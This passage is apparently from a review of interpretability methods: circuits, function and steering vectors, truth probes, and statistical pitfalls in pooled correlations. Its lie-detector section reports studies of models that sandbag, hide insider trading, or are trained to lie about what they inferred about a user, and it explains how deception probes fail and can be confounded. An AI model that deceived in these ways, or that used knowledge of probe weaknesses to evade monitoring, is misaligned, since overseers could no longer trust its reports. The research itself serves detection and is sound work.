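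The pattern reversed for circuits built from single neurons. The gap rose to 29.4 points, but only 3.9% of the neurons picked on a prompt belonged to the task's circuit. The name task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on the task.

One likely reason for the low specificity is that the circuits include components the model uses for almost any text. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole blocks of neurons. Addition was a partial exception, because its circuit had some components that the other tasks' circuits lacked. Ablating these removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

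These results weaken a common argument for circuits, that ablating one ruins the task. Ablating random components of the same kinds usually did less damage, so a circuit can beat a random baseline without being specific to its task. The circuit for an unrelated task is a better baseline. The results do not overturn the work of Wang and colleagues, whose circuit contains only attention heads and who tested what many of those heads do.

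### Moving a computation into another prompt

If an attention head carries the instruction to add, copying its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

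Before the transfer, Quirke applied three familiar tests. He checked whether ablating the head hurt performance on one kind of prompt more than on the others, and whether a probe could identify the kind of task from the head's activation. He also checked whether restoring the head's normal activation in the same prompt after an ablation repaired the damage.

Qwen's heads for clock times did well on all three. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activation from a prompt that added times into one that subtracted them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a control prompt that asked for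 the same operation as the target. The head was therefore carrying something about the prompt in general, not an instruction to add.

No head that Quirke tested passed all four tests. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 items per kind of task.

The method might also miss a real transfer. A known function vector raised Qwen's success on comparisons from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The head experiments also used prompts that named a competing task, so a head could carry a computation and still fail to override the request. The results show that transfer can't be inferred from the three earlier tests, but these models may still have transferable instructions.

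### A vector for the wrong task

Function vectors change answers in new prompts, but the change may come from a different task than the one in the examples. In a forum experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the experimenters wrote prompts that shift months by a fixed number, such as "March: June, April: July" for a shift of three. They used the method of Todd and colleagues to build a vector for each shift from 0 to 11. Adding the vector for three to the bare prompt "February:" should produce "May".

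The researchers built the vectors six times, each time with example months from a different set, and applied three common checks. The model could do the task when it saw the examples. Vectors from two separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the vectors to prompts without examples also raised accuracy, and even in the worst set it rose from 8% to 26%.

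However, vectors built from September to December mostly made the model answer with a month next to the one in the prompt, whatever the shift. For October and a shift of five, the right answer is March, but the model typically answered "September" or "November". The experimenters measured this with a margin, the share of correct answers minus the share that named a neighbouring month. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the right answer is the same month or a neighbour.

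| Months used in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, hardest shift | Margin of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The accuracy check averaged over all twelve shifts, which hid the problem. Vectors that worked only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would score 3 out of 12, or 25%, close to the 26% observed. The model had inferred the shift from the examples, since it could apply it to months that were not among them. The experimenters tried 672 combinations of layer and strength, but in none of them did the vector capture what the model was doing.

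They attribute the failures to the small number of distinct months. With only three, the examples may not make the task clear, and "name a neighbouring month" is a familiar alternative. However, all four failing sets also consisted of consecutive months, unlike the nine-month set. Testing a set such as January, April, July and October would help to separate the two explanations. The result also comes from only one model and one family of tasks.

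### Convenience and cherry-picking

Researchers who try ten templates and publish only the one that works are cherry-picking, unlike those who choose a template in advance because it is easy to analyse, though both findings may be equally narrow. A failure on new prompts can't distinguish the two cases without a record of what the researchers tried. Rerunning the analysis on fresh prompts from the original template can at least show whether they picked favourable sentences.

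Nainani and colleagues reran the name circuit on new prompts of the original type, and it reached 89.5% of the model's logit difference, about the same as the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported. The original sentences were therefore not a lucky or hand-picked sample. Wang and colleagues say they chose the task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it, which is a choice for convenience, and they published prompts on which the model does badly. Readers cannot tell from either study whether Wang and colleagues tried other tasks first. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found failures in random draws from a standard dataset, which shows that averaging over a convenient template can hide failures but is not evidence about anyone's motives.

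Lieberum and colleagues chose six topics because Chinchilla did well on them. They disclosed this, and they also reported the label changes that counted against their own explanation. Quirke also states which part of the planned grid the transfer test covered, but readers can't tell from this how the untested combinations would have turned out.

The two large circuit comparisons show how much choice researchers have, but not how earlier researchers chose their prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues got noticeably different circuits from repeated runs, so a researcher could run a search several times and publish the tidiest diagram. That diagram would be misleading about which connections matter, even if the circuit worked on new prompts.

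The month experiment shows that an innocent choice of prompts can cause similar problems. Many researchers would sensibly prefer prompts on which the model does the task well. In this experiment, the model's accuracy on the hardest shift is 83% with January to June and 38% with all twelve months, so they would choose January to June and get a vector for the wrong task.

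## Directions that work on some tasks and fail on others

The month vectors failed within one family of tasks. A researcher who gets a direction to work on a few tasks usually hopes to use it on others, but the effect differs from task to task (task heterogeneity), so the average over a few tasks isn't enough to infer the effect on the next one. Suppose a method adds 10 percentage points of accuracy on average, and its effects on individual tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. It then makes about a quarter of all tasks worse. A team that tests five tasks will usually find a positive average, but the effect on a sixth could easily be anywhere from −19 to +39 points. Testing more prompts from the same five tasks won't narrow that range. Mixing such different tasks in one dataset can also create correlations that don't exist within any single task.

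### Steering towards a behaviour

A popular way to build a steering vector, contrastive activation addition, starts from multiple-choice questions about a behaviour. To make a model more short-sighted, for example, a researcher might collect questions that offer a small reward now or a larger one later. The model processes each question twice, once with the letter of the short-sighted answer at the end and once with the letter of the other answer. The researcher records the residual stream at that letter and computes:

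steering vector = average over questions of (activation with the short-sighted answer − activation with the other answer)

The short-sighted answer is "A" in half the questions and "B" in the other half, so the difference between the letters cancels out. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at the last token of a new prompt.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, each about a different behaviour or trait, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and measured the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer. The question's steerability is the slope of the line fitted to these seven points. For example, if the difference rises steadily from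 −3 to 3 over the range of strengths, steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Every dataset contained questions with negative steerability, meaning that the vector moved the model's answers the wrong way, and in several datasets this happened on almost half of the questions. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can be positive even when a vector fails on a large minority of inputs. In one dataset, about whether the model accepts changes to its goals, most questions had similar, high steerability. In the short-sightedness dataset, the questions fell into two separate clusters.

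The target answer's letter, and whether the answer was "Yes" or "No", explain part of the variation. On some datasets the vector worked much better when the target was "B", on others when it was "A", and it generally worked better for "Yes" than for "No". Balancing the letters stops the vector from simply pointing towards "A", but the model can still respond more strongly to the vector when "A" is the target. On many datasets, these two biases left most of the variation unexplained.

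The results were more regular at the level of whole datasets. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues also built vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts with an added instruction to show or suppress the behaviour. The vectors had weaker effects on these prompts on average, but the ranking of datasets was similar, with correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors tended to carry over less well when the instruction had changed the model's behaviour more. This is a problem because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already show. The study also used only two chat models, which is a small sample, and other researchers have since tried steering on 36.

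Researchers may be able to spot an unreliable vector before they use it. In an invented model whose activations have only two numbers, suppose three questions about one behaviour give the differences (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1). Their average, (3, 0), points roughly the same way as each of them. For another behaviour, the differences are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−2, −2). Their average, about (0.33, 0.33), is short, and the third difference points in exactly the opposite direction to it.

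Braun (2025) measured this agreement on 36 datasets of the same kind in Llama 2 7B Chat, in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted in February 2026. Steering was more reliable on datasets where the activation differences from individual training examples had a higher cosine similarity to the finished vector. It was also more reliable where the activations for the two answers were better separated along the vector. Both measures can be computed from the training data alone.

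Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions, but they worked about equally well and tended to fail on the same datasets. So rewording the prompts is unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer. Braun attributes the failures to the model not representing such behaviours along anything close to a single straight line. The evidence for this is correlational and comes from one model and one question format.

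### "Opposite" in three formats

Function vectors seem more likely to generalize, since researchers build them from the attention heads that matter most for a task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the vector for a relation such as "opposite" stays the same when the format of the examples changes. They used seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, and wrote the examples in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. They used 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and format, and tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

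For a single relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. But in the largest Llama model, vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across seven different relations. The team used the same heads for every format, so the difference lies in what the heads output.

They then looked for heads that do encode the relation by comparing each head's outputs on all pairs of prompts and checking whether prompts with the same relation gave similar outputs, whatever their format. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. In all four models, none of the top five heads by this measure were among the top five function-vector heads.

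To compare the two kinds of vector, the team wrote prompts that mix examples of two tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French. When the last word was "salty", the largest Llama model began a French translation with 49% probability and gave "sweet" only 2%. The vectors for antonyms changed this as follows:

| Format of the examples | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
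|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", apparently the start of "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice examples mostly made the model start a multiple-choice answer. Across relations and models, function vectors steered more strongly when the prompt had the same format as the examples they came from, while concept vectors worked more consistently across formats but usually had smaller effects. So these models have a fairly general representation of "opposite", but the heads with the largest effect on the answer don't carry it.

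Steering results can also depend on the type of task. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon et al., 2024) tested function vectors in Llama 2-Chat 7B. The vectors did well on antonyms, synonyms, capitalization and capital cities, but when the task was to continue a negative sentence in a positive tone, the model did worse with them than with no vector. Another method, which derives its vector from whole-model activations and adds it at every layer, did better on tone and worse on the word tasks.

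Function vectors are built from the outputs of attention heads that strongly affect a task, and Brumley and colleagues found few such heads for the tone task. Some of the failure also came from where the vector was added. Researchers normally add a function vector at one layer, about a third of the way through the model. Adding it at two middle layers improved performance on tone and on a second rewriting task, removing toxic language, by up to 21% on average.

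### Truth and the word "not"

Some researchers have looked for a general direction that represents truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) searched for one without labelling statements as true or false. Because a statement and its negation can't both be true, they looked for a direction that gives the two opposite scores. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) objected that arbitrary features can also satisfy this condition. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple labelled statements, such as ones about the locations of cities, and found that a truth direction from one subject could also work on others.

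A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" can classify them correctly without tracking truth, by learning only whether a city appears with its own country. Negated sentences can test for this. In "Paris is not in France", the city and country match but the sentence is false. Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier truth probes this way. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the probes misclassified negated versions of statements from their training data. Bürger and colleagues therefore trained on affirmative and negated statements together.

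In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at the exact words of an answer. These probes detected errors better than existing methods, but they generalized only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. This is evidence against a universal truth direction.

Probes work better on new tasks when they are trained on more varied data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) used more than 40 datasets in 17 categories, from trivia to turning tables into text. A probe trained on many datasets reached about 70% accuracy on types of task it had not seen, 14 points higher than a probe trained on one dataset. This is good evidence of some shared signal, but a detector that is wrong about 30% of the time is of limited use for checking individual answers.

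Whether a wrong answer can be detected also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguished wrong answers that follow misleading associations learned in training from those with no basis in what the model learned. Activations for the baseless answers formed distinct clusters, which probes can detect, but those for answers that followed misleading associations largely overlapped with activations for correct answers, and standard detectors failed on them.

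### Lie detectors

Detecting lies differs from detecting false statements, because a model lies only if it states something it believes to be false. Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher lie score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores well below 0.5 ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies, so its effect has changed sign.

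A direction can appear to carry over to a new task when both tasks contain the same irrelevant cue. *Rift* (2026) tested three subjects, including geography and science, and a probe trained on lies about 12 facts in one subject scored 1.0 on the other two. Every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. *Rift* warns that the probe could have learned to recognise the game instead of the lying. Testing on other subjects can't rule this out, because the same game produced those lies too.

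Natarajan and colleagues used a better-known probe, which learns to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be deceptive. Its developers had reported AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In another model, Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored only 0.518 on sandbagging. Across ten datasets, its scores averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.984 on a persuasion game to 0.374 on questions that put the model under pressure to lie about known facts.

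The team then trained probes with dozens of other pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The best all-round probe, chosen on held-out examples from three of the datasets, raised the average only to 0.721. The average reached 0.797 when the team chose the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at specific kinds of deception, but they chose after seeing the test scores, so luck probably inflated that result. On the known-facts questions, a probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

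Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations nearly always separate lies from honest answers within one dataset. But each probe may have learned to detect a different kind of deception, or a quirk of its dataset.

These tests mostly tried the probes on lies that a prompt had asked for or encouraged. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) broadened the range with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that also includes models trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report that two established types of detector were close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. They think some of these failures are hard to interpret. If developers train a model to claim that the sky is green, the model may come to believe that, in which case there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues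 surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said.

They therefore trained 13 models that reveal their beliefs in their written reasoning. One model reasons that the user is female and uses this when it translates her sentences into French, but when she asks, it says it doesn't know her gender. The team compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers:

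- On lies that a prompt had asked for, the three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85.
- On the 13 trained models, the same three scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65.
- A judge model that reads the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the team had selected models whose reasoning reveals the lie.

The original success is therefore limited to prompted lies. It held up well on those lies. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones.

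Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result for the honest-or-deceptive probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. The share of lies it caught fell to 73.2% because the team fixed an error in how the code set the threshold, not because they tested more tasks.

### What the probes had learned

By September 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had tested more directly why these probes fail. It asked three models to play characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. For each question, it also collected the true answer that the same model gives as a normal assistant. The paper counts as a lie any answer that contradicts the assistant's usual belief, though it is debatable whether a role-playing model lies.

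In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could then succeed just by recognising the conspiracy theorist's prompt. In the second, the team placed both answers after that prompt, which removes the clue. Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model finds the wrong answer more probable.
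- Persona belief: the character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

The table gives AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for five existing types of probe and a new one:

| Training data of the probe | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
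|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
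| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes did well in the first test but fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. In the compliance test, all five scored below 0.2 because they consistently rated wrong answers in the required brackets above right answers. In ordinary training data, honest answers are usually also obedient, so a probe can fit the data without distinguishing honesty from obedience.

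von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe by adding one ingredient to the chat-format statements (they also added a third subject, chemical symbols). The extra examples instruct the model to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer is the disobedient and unlikely one. The perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising, as the team acknowledges. The persona results are better evidence, and in all three models the new probe stayed at or above 0.900 with either prompt.

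The same people designed the probe and the tests, and other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the last three tests but scored 0.171 with the shared prompt.

Access to more of a model's internals doesn't solve this problem by itself. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used the Liars' Bench data to train probes on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the benefit came from adding the first hidden layer, counting back from the output. On types of lies missing from the training data, larger probes helped, but adding further layers did not always help. One plausible reason is that extra layers also give a probe more ways to pick up peculiarities of the lies in its training data.

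### A science direction on other questions

Correctness directions can also change sign between ordinary benchmarks. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each question, they subtracted the average activation after the wrong answers from the activation after the right answer, then averaged the 50 differences to get the direction. To answer a new question, they took the dot product of each option's activation with the direction and picked the option with the highest score.

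As a baseline, they used the option whose text the model found most probable, adjusted for length. The table shows how many percentage points the ARC direction gained or lost against that baseline:

| Test | Qwen, 1.5B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
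| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The direction raised accuracy on biology and history but lowered it by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag. It may carry no relevant information for that task, rather than pointing towards wrong endings. Random guessing among HellaSwag's four endings would get 25% right, so accuracy would fall by 15 points from a baseline of 40% and by 25 points from a baseline of 50%.

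Even with a new direction fitted on 50 HellaSwag questions, the method lowered Gemma's score by 4.7 points and Llama's by 16.4 relative to the baseline, though it raised Qwen's by 6.4. With the direction from a different task, scores were lower still, by about 17 points in Qwen, 12 in Gemma and 10 in Llama.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the pattern to the angles between directions. They found that the directions for science, biology and TruthfulQA were nearly orthogonal in most models, and concluded that models have separate notions of correctness. But the science and biology directions were also nearly orthogonal in the small Qwen model, where the science direction added 20.4 points on biology, so the angle doesn't predict which transfers succeed. The biology direction came from at most a few dozen questions, and noise may have made it look more different from the others than it is.

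The largest gains in the study, 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, required a direction fitted on TruthfulQA questions. The ARC direction also failed to help on questions without answer options. The team had a model write five answers to each question in a trivia set, then used the direction to pick one. The picks were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have scored 46.7%. The team attributes the failure to the format, because the written answers were longer and more varied than the short options in ARC.

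How much a probe on activations improves error detection based on a model's outputs depends on the task. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined a probe with a detector that used only outputs. On questions about whether an identifier exists in a database, adding the probe raised AUROC by only 0.0016 in Qwen and 0.0040 in Llama, because the output detector was already close to perfect. On multiple-choice questions, it raised AUROC by 0.0289 in Qwen and 0.0596 in Llama, although the probe alone was weaker there.

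Directions have worked better for numerical estimates. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), researchers asked language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for economic statistics. A linear model trained on the activations and a few dozen known values was often more accurate than the language model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. After training on other statistics, the linear model could also be more accurate than the written answers on a statistic for which it had no known values.

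## Correlations created by pooling tasks

To find out what makes a steering vector work on new prompts, researchers often look for correlations across many vectors. If the vectors come from several tasks, a correlation may reflect differences between the tasks rather than a relationship within them. In Simpson's paradox, a trend that appears in each of several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The groups can be tasks, models, layers or circuits of different sizes.

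### Where a pooled correlation comes from

A correlation has the same sign as the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. If every task supplies the same number of data points, the covariance splits exactly into two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within tasks + covariance of the task means

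Suppose a researcher takes pairs of vectors for the same task and measures how similar the two vectors are and how accurate the model is when one replaces the other. Here are two invented pairs for each of three tasks:

| Task | First pair (similarity, accuracy) | Second pair (similarity, accuracy) | Task mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| Rhymes | (0.7, 0.0) | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1) |
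| Plurals | (0.7, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.0) | (0.8, 0.9) |

In every task, the more similar pair does better, and the covariance within the task is 0.01. If the researcher studies opposites and rhymes, the covariance of the task means is −0.0625. The total covariance is −0.0525 and the pooled correlation is −0.72, so similar vectors seem to make worse replacements. If the researcher studies opposites and plurals, the covariance of the means is +0.0375 and the pooled correlation is +0.98. The relationship within tasks is the same in both cases, so the sign changes only because the second task is different. Measuring thousands more pairs from the same two tasks would not fix this.

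### Three tasks, only one of which worked

Much the same happened in a study of whether function vectors survive a change of wording. The study, which Nadaf (2026) calls preliminary in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks with eight templates each: giving the opposite of a word, writing a word in capitals, and reversing the sentiment of a phrase. Nadaf built each vector by averaging the residual stream at the last token over prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over comparison prompts, which is simpler than the head-based method of Todd and colleagues.

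Nadaf then took the vector from one template, such as "The opposite of hot is", and added it while the model processed prompts in another, such as "antonym(hot) =". Transfer accuracy is the share of these prompts the model answered correctly. Eight templates give 56 ordered pairs, and with 16 layers and three tasks that makes 2,688 pairs per model. Across all of them, the correlation between the cosine similarity of the two vectors and the transfer accuracy was −0.572. Taken at face value, this correlation means that the more alike two vectors are, the worse one works in place of the other.

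The breakdown by task comes from a post that Nadaf submitted to the forum LessWrong. Moderators rejected it, citing a ban on text that AI wrote or edited and a high bar for new users. It covers the base model and the instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests:

| Task | Accuracy on own template, base | Correlation, base | Accuracy on own template, tuned | Correlation, tuned |
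|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.573 | −0.152 | 0.649 | +0.263 |
| Capitals | 0.000 | −0.099 | 0.111 | +0.010 |
| Sentiment | 0.021 | +0.253 | 0.059 | +0.066 |
| All three pooled | | −0.572 | | −0.361 |

In the base model, the three within-task correlations average almost exactly zero, and the strong negative trend comes from differences between the task means. Vectors for capitals and sentiment barely worked even on the template they came from, but they were very similar to one another. Vectors for opposites worked fairly well and were less similar. Nadaf suggests that failed vectors mostly contain traces of the prompt's format, which vary less between templates than task content does. This is plausible, but the post does not test it directly.

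The tuned model is the clearer example of Simpson's paradox, because all three of its within-task correlations are positive while the pooled one is negative. In the base model, two of the three are slightly negative, so the trend shrinks within tasks without consistently reversing. These correlations also pool 16 layers. When Nadaf split the data into 48 combinations of task and layer, one had a significant negative correlation, nine had significant positive ones, and 38 had no significant correlation. With 56 pairs in each combination, a correlation must reach about 0.26 in either direction to be significant, so the test could have missed weak relationships among the 38.

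Other summaries of the same data were just as misleading. In the base model, 438 pairs had a similarity above 0.80 and a transfer accuracy below 0.40. These pairs are weak evidence that similar vectors can behave differently, because 428 of them came from capitals and sentiment, where there was hardly any successful behaviour to transfer. The tuned model had only 70 such pairs because it had far fewer highly similar pairs to begin with. In each model, about 97% of highly similar pairs failed, so the lower count doesn't show that the extra training made vectors more reliable.

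Nadaf found the error before publishing anything. In the post, he describes −0.572 as an artefact of mixing tasks and admits that he nearly wrote a paper taking it at face value. The larger study that followed tested whether this explanation was right.

### Why 2,688 pairs are so few

The post reports a p-value below 10⁻²³³ for the pooled correlation. This means that a correlation this strong would almost never arise by chance if the two quantities were unrelated and the pairs were independent, but the pairs are far from independent. They come from only 384 vectors, and swapping the two templates in a pair gives the same cosine similarity again. Most importantly, the 896 pairs from one task all share whatever makes that task easy or hard.

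A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations such data are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of pairs, m is the number per task, and ρ measures how alike pairs from the same task are. ρ ranges from 0, if they are no more alike than pairs from different tasks, to 1, if they are identical. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the 2,688 pairs count as 2,688 / (1 + 895 × 0.5), or about 6, independent observations. With six observations, a correlation of −0.572 has a p-value of about 0.24 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.94 to +0.45.

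If ρ were 0.1, the pairs would count as about 30, and if it were 1, they would count as exactly 3. A value near 0.5 is reasonable for transfer accuracy, because the task alone explained 40% to 59% of its variance in the larger study. The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide for correlations, where the effective number also depends on how strongly the similarities cluster by task. Still, it shows why writing more templates would not have helped. As the number of pairs per task grows, the effective number approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ, which here is 3 / 0.5 = 6. Twelve tasks with the same ρ would count as about 24.

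### Twelve tasks and six models

Nadaf's larger study used twelve tasks, including synonyms, capital cities, translation into Spanish, past tenses, plurals and spelling words backwards. He tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some tasks in the preliminary study had shared templates, so he wrote eight new templates for each task, with none shared between tasks. This gave 672 template pairs per model and 4,032 across the six models, each measured at many layers.

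He then predicted transfer accuracy in two steps, first from the task alone and then from the task plus the cosine similarity. The last two columns show the share of variance that each step explained:

| Model | Pooled correlation | Mean within-task correlation | Explained by task | Added by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | +0.013 | +0.007 | 0.402 | 0.009 |
| Llama, tuned | +0.070 | not given | 0.512 | 0.011 |
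| Gemma, base | +0.058 | −0.018 | 0.527 | 0.003 |
| Gemma, tuned | +0.126 | +0.083 | 0.563 | 0.010 |
| Mistral, base | −0.199 | −0.011 | 0.527 | 0.006 |
| Mistral, tuned | −0.187 | +0.139 | 0.585 | 0.002 |

On the original base model, the pooled correlation went from −0.572 to +0.013, so the effect vanished. The paper attributes this to the small sample. That is correct if "sample" refers to the three tasks, but having so few tasks mattered only because two of them had failed in the same way. The finding that similarity predicts little within a task still held.

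The paper slightly overstates its result when it concludes that similarity is useless once the task is known. In the regression, similarity had a positive coefficient in all six models. The within-task correlations for opposites, capitals and past tenses were also positive in all five models that the paper lists. But the effect is small. Similarity explains at most about 2% of the variance that the task leaves unexplained, and some tasks have negative correlations. On the base Llama, the correlations ranged from −0.51 for naming a word's category to +0.28 for capitals, though the −0.51 is probably noise because the category task hardly worked on that model.

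In the post, Nadaf had recommended leaving out tasks whose vectors score below 0.50 on their own template, while the paper mostly uses a cutoff of 0.10. The stricter cutoff would leave only five tasks on the base Llama, with correlations averaging +0.07, so the conclusion would be much the same. Very high scores are also a problem, because a task that nearly always succeeds leaves little variation for similarity to explain. Six of the eight plural vectors were right every time on their own template.

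The two Mistral models still show a negative pooled correlation. Since the regression found a positive relationship within tasks, tasks with more similar vectors must have transferred worse on average. Spelling words backwards fits this pattern, because its eight vectors shared a common direction more than those of any other task and almost never worked on Mistral. Nadaf attributes the negative correlation to easy tasks having high similarity and high transfer, while hard tasks have mixed similarity and low transfer, but that would push the pooled correlation up.

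Pooling also affects the paper's search for a better predictor of steering. Nadaf measured how much adding a vector helped the logit lens decode the right answer, and correlated that with how well the vector steered the model. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.88, which he says far exceed those for cosine similarity. But he calculated them across 9 to 12 tasks, whereas the cosine similarity correlations are across pairs within a task. Easy tasks could score well on both measures without one predicting the other within any task. A fair comparison would test both predictors across tasks or both within them.

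Changing the template mattered less than the failures of multiple-choice vectors in other studies would suggest. On the base Llama, vectors for opposites were 73.8% accurate on their own template and 74.4% accurate on the others. Accuracy fell most for Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%. However, all the templates required a short open answer, and the accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best layer and strength.

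### The explanation for capitals

Nadaf had also argued that the vectors for capitalizing words failed because language models process tokens instead of letters. Turning "hello" into "HELLO" is therefore not a simple lookup, and adding a single direction to the activations may not be able to do it. He thought the vectors for opposites worked because the model only has to retrieve a stored association.

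Before running the larger study, Nadaf predicted an accuracy of at most 0.05 for capitals. The average over the six models was 0.473, and the same base Llama that had scored 0.00 now scored 0.41. A second letter-based task, naming a word's first letter, averaged 0.632, compared with a prediction of 0.05 to 0.20.

The new templates are the most likely reason for the change. On the base Llama, the vector from "The uppercase version of {X} is" scored 0.90, and the one from "{X} in uppercase is" scored 0.00. Nadaf also now reports the best result over all layers and strengths, which raises scores. That can't explain the whole difference, because the earlier vectors failed at every layer and strength he tried. Adding a single vector can therefore make this model capitalize words, and the original failure was specific to the prompts.

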